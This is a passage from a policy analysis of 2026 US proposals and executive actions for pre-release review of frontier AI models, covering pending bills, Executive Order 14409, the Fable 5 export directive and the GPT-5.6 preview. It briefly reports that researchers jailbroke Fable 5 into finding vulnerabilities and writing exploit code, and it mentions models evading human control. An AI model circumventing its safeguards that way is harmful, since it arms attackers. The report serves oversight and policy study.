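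Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to get a court order before stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. A company would therefore get an independent hearing before losing its product. The drawback is that this process may be too slow to prevent a release. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge who knows little about AI would have to accept the department's technical case almost at once, and a developer can publish a model's weights in minutes.

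### De Mooy's five tests

De Mooy wrote in August 2026 about the government's secret framework under Order 14409, but her five tests apply to any review process. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer each one. The table uses them to assess the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

| De Mooy's question | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Training compute above 10^26 operations |
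| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for each final one; the order lapses |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | The Secretary may single out people or uses, without set criteria for choosing them |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Ask for a hearing in the department, then sue over a final order |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Final orders, with redactions; Congress also gets provisional orders within three days |

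The bill handles the second question well but the last less well. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, so customers might not learn that a model was under one until it stopped working. De Mooy asks for prompt public notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. She also wants consequences if the authority fails to report, such as notifying an inspector general and, after repeated failures, ending the program unless Congress renews it.

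De Mooy favors a time limit, after which a model could be released unless the government invoked a specific legal power to delay it further and gave its reasons. This is a good discipline for officials who have such a power and can use it quickly. If they lack that power, the proposal has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

Her five tests concern only procedure. An authority could publish its thresholds, meet its deadlines, explain its decision well and pass all five, yet still clear a model that helps people make nerve agents. The protection a review provides depends on the standard that officials apply.

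### What would justify blocking a model

The federal proposals fall roughly into two groups: those that require a developer to satisfy someone before release, and those that require the government to show danger. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act belongs to the first, stricter group because it requires approval. The bill's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service on December 3, 2026, promises oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for placing independent monitors inside AI companies and legally requiring every company to have them.

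The SAFE AI Act combines both approaches. Besides safety standards and government testing, it would create an emergency power reserved for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger," according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This division is sensible because a developer that fails a routine standard would have to fix its model before release, while officials could act faster against a model already in use if they can show a higher level of danger.

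The original FRONTIER Act has only the emergency power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that, before using it, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

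The words "single incident" exclude losses spread across many incidents. If a model carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. "Material" is also vague, because the bill sets no minimum probability. Officials might estimate a 2 percent chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 500 people, or ten expected deaths. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that risk is material.

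The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm may be years away. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year arguably poses a present risk. A developer would reply that Congress must have used "imminent" to mean that the harm itself is near. The scope of the Secretary's power could depend on which reading a court prefers.

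The bill also sets different tests for evaluators and for the Secretary. Independent organizations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An organization that thought the risk imminent would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. But if it found that the risks outweighed the benefits without being imminent, the Secretary could not use the emergency power to stop the model.

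Anthropic's draft has similar thresholds for deaths and damage but covers fewer dangers. According to Baker Botts, the risk must be foreseeable and near-term, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, was broader. Khan describes it as modeled on aviation regulation, with a government able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. It is much easier to prove that a model failed a test than that it poses a near-term risk of mass death.

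The evidence against a model would come largely from outside evaluators, who would also have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian account of reporting by Reuters and Politico, says companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition would weaken the incentive to favor the company but not remove it, because an evaluator may want to be hired again.

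The evidence that the FRONTIER Act requires depends partly on the Secretary's choices. Before making a formal finding, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department had published. If the department had published none, the Secretary would not need to prepare an assessment. The provision was probably meant to keep decisions scientific, but it gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish methods.

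Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another version in September. They were discussing requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks, giving the federal government power to block certain unsafe models, and creating a right to challenge a decision to block a model in court. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

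### Powers over models inside the company

The proposals differ in how much they regulate what a company does before release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict development and internal use as well as deployment. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making a copy. According to Mehr News Agency, Anthropic's draft would not let any federal agency suspend development or internal use on its own authority. The compulsory evaluation in OpenAI's proposal would apply only before public release, although outside assessors would periodically look at powerful models in internal use.

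The plan that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put forward on November 30, 2026 is noticeably stricter than the draft his company had shared with Congress weeks earlier. Common Dreams reports that companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Outside evaluators would work in the companies with "employee-like access," and the government could block models it judged unsafe.

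The most unusual part is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. The other proposals delay customers' access to a model, whereas this one would delay its use by the company's own researchers. If each generation of models took six months to build, a 90-day wait would make the cycle 50% longer. If AI shortened the work to one month, the same wait would make each cycle four times as long. The rule would therefore slow development most when progress was fastest, which is presumably what Amodei intends. It would be hard to enforce, since engineers use models for many small tasks and someone would have to decide which of them count as building a successor.

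Amodei rejects a complete pause as unworkable and undesirable. Some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. These critics want a different kind of law. A review period gives officials time to examine a model, on the assumption that companies will keep building more capable ones.

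### The proposals side by side

The original FRONTIER Act contains no waiting period before release, so the table gives the length of an emergency order as its time allowed. "Unclear" means that the sponsors' announcements and the press reports cited here do not settle the point.

| Proposal | Standard for blocking | Who decides | Evidence | Time allowed | Internal use covered? | Status in December 2026 |
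|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Federal government | Tests by independent organizations | Unclear | Unclear | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards; serious and immediate danger in emergencies | Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators | Unclear | Yes | Outline published November 19 |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Written finding; a preliminary judgment for the first 45 days | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Yes | In House committee |
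| FRONTIER Act, revised | Power to block dangerous models; test unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Summary of November 19, without bill text |
| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Case put to the court | Unclear | Not by agency order; court's power unclear | Private draft |
| Amodei's plan | Model judged unsafe | Federal government | Company assessment and independent tests | Possible 60 to 90 days before building a successor | Yes | Outline published November 30 |
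| OpenAI's plan | None | Developer | CAISI evaluation | Deadline set by Congress, then release | Periodic assessment only | Published in June |
| American AI Security Act | NSA recommendations not carried out | NSA | Access to the model, with training and test information | 30 days, perhaps 30 more, then release | Unclear | In House committees |

The laws would also need penalties that deter very rich companies. Defying a FRONTIER order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. Broadband Breakfast reports that fines under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach $20 million a day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might decide it could afford either fine if a rival were about to overtake it, though its executives would probably fear prosecution more.

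Several of the proposals are still changing. Lau and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, but that the original Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on. The revised bill would also let states keep stronger laws, while the original would have barred them from adding new duties in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) calls the revised rule "floor preemption."

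LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original bill and shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and thought that a combined package could reach the House floor in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

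## Voluntary review backed by export controls: the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026, none of the bills that would let federal officials stop a model's release had become law. Officials nevertheless used a 2018 export control statute to force one frontier model off the market in June, and they held back another for nearly two weeks with only a request.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

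President Trump signed a softened version of the order on June 2. An earlier draft, which the administration scrapped in May, would have made testing mandatory and allowed 90 days for it, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

Section 3 of the final text, on the White House website, gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of cyber skills and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark has a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give officials access, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses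 of critical infrastructure.

The order gives officials up to 30 days of access before the developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners. Press accounts, including The Next Web's headline, often describe this period as the 30 days before release, but the public may have to wait much longer than the partners do. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, it could let officials in on September 1, and their access period would end a month before general release. The order sets no time limit for the stage between the partners' access and the public's, which is when officials held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

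The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing and preclearance applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that hands over a model for 30 days cannot use the order to sue if officials take 40 days.

Officials were testing models well before the order. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, it had already run 40 evaluations, according to *Daily AI News* (2026). Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* adds that CAISI tests versions without guardrails for hacking and other misuse, and had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's directives. Testing without guardrails shows what users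 could get from a model if every safeguard failed, but not how hard the safeguards are to defeat, which was the issue in the Fable 5 case.

### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive cybersecurity.

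The government had seen Fable 5 before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced the release, according to reporting by The Information relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

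Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

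According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which cites Reuters, the letter's stated reason was the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the suspected jailbreak only verbally.

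The export controls allowed American customers to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not check customers' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who could still use its older models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

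Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and because Commerce had sent its letter privately, outsiders had no official account of the flaw to compare with the company's.

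A defender of the directive could reply that officials had to act before anyone had run those comparisons, because a bypass that exposes minor flaws might expose serious ones within days. That argument justifies a pause of a few days for testing, but it is a weaker justification for a license requirement that lasts until the department chooses to lift it.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after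 the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

The withdrawal came with conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

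### An export law used to recall a model

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

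Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the letter cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

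Neither fits well. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A rule about military intelligence in countries like China and Russia is also an odd basis for denying access to Canadians.

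Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, filed the first lawsuit, asking a court to annul the directive partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Since the department has withdrawn the directive, a judge may find the case moot. The legal theory behind the directive would then remain untested, and companies would still have to take it seriously.

Export law also matches the danger poorly. The letter would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian nurse working in Ohio. It led to a full shutdown in June only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving the Americans, and the letter would then have done far less to contain a jailbreak.

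### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

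According to The Decoder's account of the memo, officials would approve access under the request "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. Altman hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. Even after OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman to warn him against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

OpenAI had intended to open the model to everyone on June 26, but about 20 companies got it that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and argued that it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the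 customers," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

The administration agreed to a broad launch on July 8. The next day, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made changes during the discussions, but Altman did not explain what they were. The public therefore cannot judge whether the delay made the model any safer.

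| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Legal power | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | None cited; a request |
| Stated reason | Misuse by foreign military intelligence | Security concerns |
| Duration | 18 days of controls | 12 days from preview to approval of a broad launch |
| Effect on customers | Everyone lost access; some US organizations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks | About 20 companies had access; the rest waited |
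| Changes by the developer | New classifier, reporting and cooperation commitments | "Many changes," not described |

OpenAI's tests had put the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below "Critical," the highest cyber level on the company's scale. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Nobody outside the government knows whether it would have passed the NSA's threshold. The framework for deciding that was not due until August, so officials were conducting the review before they had finished writing its rules.

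### The unpublished August framework

The administration completed the framework by its August 1 deadline and went through it on August 4 with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous accounts of those meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The order's test covered only cyber skills. "National security risks" could extend that test to biological weapons or merely restate it more loosely.

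The framework excludes open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. Judged by risk alone, open models need review before release more than closed ones do, because nobody can recall published weights. The reason for the exclusion may be practical, since the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would have little reason to volunteer for an American security review. But the exclusion also means that an American company has no review process, even a voluntary one, to go through before publishing a model's weights.

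During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, the review would also restrict a company's internal use of its new model, which no American law in force does. For a company that relies on its latest model for research, the 30 days would then be considerably more disruptive than a delayed product launch.

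Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This lets testers see the real safeguards instead of an early draft, but any serious problem found so late will be harder to fix. A mix of officials will run the review, with no single office in charge. After Lutnick's call to Altman, developers may reasonably be unsure whose approval is enough.

### Secrecy and the large companies

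The best argument for secrecy is that attackers and developers could exploit a published benchmark. That argument does not apply to the whole framework, which the government has not classified, according to The Next Web. An official responded that a document should not be released just because it is unclassified. That is true, but attackers would gain little from knowing when the 30 days start or whether an open-weight developer may apply.

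In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a lack of accountability would erode public trust. In a statement on the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, describes the framework as the only federal check on models before deployment and argues that Congress needs to see it while it considers legislation.

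Some critics go further and charge that the secrecy favors the biggest companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) makes this argument, noting that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. The leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Semafor. Smaller rivals cannot prepare for a review if they have never read its terms. Nolan reports another fear among open-weight developers, that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved."

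But companies that the framework leaves out have some advantages. They face fewer obstacles, as Nolan also points out, and they can release a competing product while a larger rival waits. So far, the visible harm from federal intervention has fallen on the leading companies. Anthropic lost its best product for more than two weeks, and OpenAI missed its launch date.

The charge is strongest on information. A start-up nearing the frontier with a closed model is in the worst position, because it may soon be covered and does not know the rules. It is much harder to establish whether the framework shifts customers toward the large companies, and Nolan describes a worry about losing sales rather than actual losses. Publishing everything except the benchmark and threshold would remove most of the information gap at little risk to security.

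### Models released since August

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case under the new arrangement. The company had already slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the Critical cyber level. In early September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review "productive" and acknowledged that it was voluntary, but said "we of course did it."

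OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the first to reach Critical, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Selected organizations got access first, and paying users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

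By OpenAI's own ratings, officials held up the less dangerous model for twelve days but let the more dangerous one reach ordinary customers within days of its first release. Several innocent explanations are possible. Astra had extra safeguards, OpenAI restricted its riskiest abilities, and officials may have started reviewing it much earlier or become better at reviewing. Without the framework or any published finding on either model, outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered, or whether officials applied the same standard to both models.

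Less is known about Anthropic's later models. The company released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Neither ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government* nor MacRumors' item on the 5.2 models mentions a government review. This is only weak evidence that no review took place, because the order does not require anyone to announce one. In June, Anthropic promised officials early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards and staff to help with the tests. It is unclear whether a ".1" or ".2" update counts as such an advance, and the promise is worded loosely enough that Anthropic has some room to decide.

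### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed another agreement at the White House. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Under the accord, each company promised to set up internal controls, have a team check that they work, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. The controls should monitor a model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text. The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and its controls begin during training, but it gives the government no new access to models and does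 not delay any release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. The accord's text does allow that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

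The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, The Standard (2026) reports.

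Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could meet every date by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor had examined nothing by the end of January. It could also release a new model in the meantime without breaking any of these commitments.

### Licensing in practice

Free-market and progressive critics both describe this arrangement as de facto licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing,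 although no single step does. It contends that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every later developer, and that a request from the White House is therefore voluntary in name only.

The government says companies cooperate by choice. A White House spokesperson told The Information that officials were working with developers on "shared approaches." The text of the order and Altman's description of the Astra review support that account. No law requires a developer to submit a model, and officials eventually allowed the wide release of every model they are publicly known to have held back, except the deliberately restricted Mythos 5.

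Officials have not always kept to that vocabulary. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes a post Lutnick wrote when the Fable 5 controls ended, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Officials also acted like a licensing office when they approved customers one by one and warned a company not to launch without more signatures. OpenAI went along with a process it openly disliked, two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its main product. It said cooperating was the fastest way to a broad release, which is a sensible reason but doesn't suggest that it chose freely.

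The Center for American Progress is less convincing when it suggests that the administration was punishing a company for refusing its requests. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks and let them attack Fable 5 before launch. But it had also been in a separate fight with the Pentagon since February over the military use of its models, and the Amazon technique exposed flaws that rival models could also find. Those facts make it reasonable to ask whether officials singled the company out, but they do not prove it. The think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president holding such power in secret, unchecked by the courts or Congress. A president could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model and not the other.

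The Fable 5 case also shows that the arrangement is in one way worse for developers than licensing, because a license gives its holder something to rely on. Anthropic took part in government testing, reportedly heard no objection, released the model, and lost it three days later. A developer that submits a model today gets no published standard and no decision that binds the Commerce Department. Most of the bills before Congress would provide at least some of that.

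"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what the leading developers of closed models faced in June and July. It never described the position of open-weight developers, whom the framework does not cover. The evidence that it applied in the autumn is weaker, with one confirmed review and no known delay at the government's request. The description would be properly tested if a leading developer declined the review and released a powerful closed model anyway, but none is known to have tried.

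## What counts as one deployment: bundles, model families and later changes

Before officials can review a deployment, someone has to decide what it includes. The unit of review could be the model's weights, one product that uses them, or everything a developer launches in the same month. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model but have different safeguards and customers, so officials who reviewed only the weights would have found no difference between them.

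The danger of a release depends on the model's capabilities, its safeguards, the tools it can use, how long it works without a person checking, and who can use it. Reviewers who assess each part separately can miss a danger that appears only when the parts work together, but if they assess only the whole, they can let a good part make up for a bad one.

### Two features that pass alone and fail together

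In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to add two features to its chatbot. An agent mode would let the model work on a task for hours, and network access would let it reach other computers. The authority runs a hazard test of 100 hacking tasks and opens an in-depth review if the model completes at least 20.

| Version tested | Tasks completed | In-depth review? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chatbot | 8% | No |
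| With agent mode only | 12% | No |
| With network access only | 15% | No |
| With both | 34% | Yes |

Many of the tasks require the model to probe another computer, study the response and try again for hours. To do this, the model needs both network access to reach the target and agent mode to continue beyond a few attempts.

If the developer files the features separately, both pass. Officials would not catch the problem by adding up the separate results either. Agent mode adds 4 points to the chatbot's score and network access adds 7, for a predicted total of 19 percent, just under the line. Using the two features together adds another 15 points.

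The same thing can happen when the features arrive months apart. If agent mode clears in March and the developer files network access in June, the June result depends on which version officials test. They would find 34 percent if they added network access to the product customers are using by then, and 15 percent if they added it to the old chatbot. A sensible rule would therefore require officials to test each new feature together with everything the developer has already released or is filing at the same time.

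Officials cannot test every combination of features, since ten features that can each be on or off give 2^10, or 1,024, versions. Instead, they can start with every feature on and, if the score is too high, switch features off one at a time to find which to refuse. This shortcut fails if a feature interferes with the model and lowers the score, so testers should also try leaving out any feature that seems to do so.

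When a developer publishes a model's weights, the features it lists hardly matter, because anyone who downloads the model can add an agent mode and a network connection. Officials would have to test the weights with the best tools outsiders could plausibly build.

### When a strong product hides a weak one

Joint review can also let a product with weak safeguards pass. Suppose a developer offers one model through a chat app and a programming interface. The app handles 95 percent of all requests, and its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous ones. The interface handles the other 5 percent and blocks only 60 percent of dangerous ones. If the authority requires a block rate of 95 percent and averages the two by traffic, the combined rate is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60, or about 97 percent, so the developer passes even though the interface alone would fail.

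But attackers do not spread themselves across products as ordinary customers do. Once they learn that the interface is weaker, they will all use it, and 40 of every 100 dangerous requests will get through. The combined figure could also improve without any fix to the interface. If the app grew to 99 percent of the traffic, the combined figure would rise to 98.6 percent.

These two examples suggest treating capabilities and safeguards differently. Officials should measure what the model can do with all its features together, since a user can combine them. They should require each way of accessing the model to pass the safeguard test on its own, since an attacker can choose the weakest.

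### Tests for joint or separate assessment

When two products use the same model weights, testers have good reason to use the same evidence for both. For example, they need to measure the model's knowledge of pathogens only once. But they may still have to reach a separate decision on each product, as they would have for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The reason for assessing components together is stronger when the safety of one depends on another. If a developer argues that its model is safe because a filter screens every request, officials cannot judge the model without also assessing the filter. They should also reopen the clearance if the developer later removes the filter.

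Simultaneous release is the weakest reason to treat several products as one deployment. Grouping them saves the authority some paperwork, but products launched on the same day may have nothing in common, and a product may be dangerous in combination with one launched a year earlier.

Interacting risks are the best reason to count a bundle as one deployment, but officials often cannot know whether risks interact until they have tested the parts together. A workable law could presume that the risks interact whenever one user or agent can use both parts in the same task, and let the developer rebut that presumption with test results.

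Officials also need to know whether they can refuse one part of a bundle and clear the rest. If the developer can switch off network access without affecting agent mode, officials can decide on each separately, even if the two were tested together. Otherwise, refusing either one blocks both.

| Parts | Same weights? | Does one depend on the other? | Do the risks interact? | Can officials refuse one alone? | Suitable treatment |
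|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mode and network access | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Joint test, separate decisions |
| Chat app and programming interface | Yes | No | Little | Yes | One capability test, two safeguard tests |
| Model and the filter that protects it | No | Yes | Yes | No | One assessment and one decision |
| Hosted model and its published weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | One capability test, stricter decision on the weights |
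| Coding model and unrelated image model | No | No | Unlikely | Yes | Separate reviews |

### Interdependent mergers

Competition authorities face a similar problem when companies agree on several deals at once. The German energy companies RWE and E.ON announced a swap of businesses in March 2018, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 41/26* (2026). RWE would get much of E.ON's electricity generation and 16.67 percent of its shares, and E.ON would get RWE's networks and retail business. Neither company would carry out one part without the others.

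The European Commission reviewed the two takeovers separately. It cleared RWE's without conditions in February 2019 and E.ON's seven months later, after requiring changes. The German and British competition authorities cleared the share purchase. Several municipal energy companies argued in court that the swap was a single deal and that it divided the German market between RWE and E.ON.

They lost on March 19, 2026. Kupka, Mitouard and Lora Ronco explain in *Clarifications on EU Merger Control and Antitrust Rules* (2026) that the court set two conditions for treating several transactions as one. The transactions must be interdependent, so that none would go ahead without the others, and together they must give one company, or several companies jointly, control over one or more other companies. The swap met the first condition but not the second, because E.ON and RWE each ended up controlling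 different businesses.

An AI authority that copied both conditions would get the hacking example wrong. Agent mode and network access end up in one product, which resembles the court's condition about the result. But they are not interdependent, because the developer would be willing to sell either without the other. Merger law can require interdependence because its test is meant to identify a single change of control. In AI review, officials mainly need to know whether the parts end up in one working system, however the developer plans to sell them.

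The case also illustrates a practical problem with separate reviews. Kupka and colleagues advise companies to plan for the possibility that one part of a deal will clear months after another or be prohibited. A developer whose product needs two clearances would face the same risk.

### Bundled medical devices

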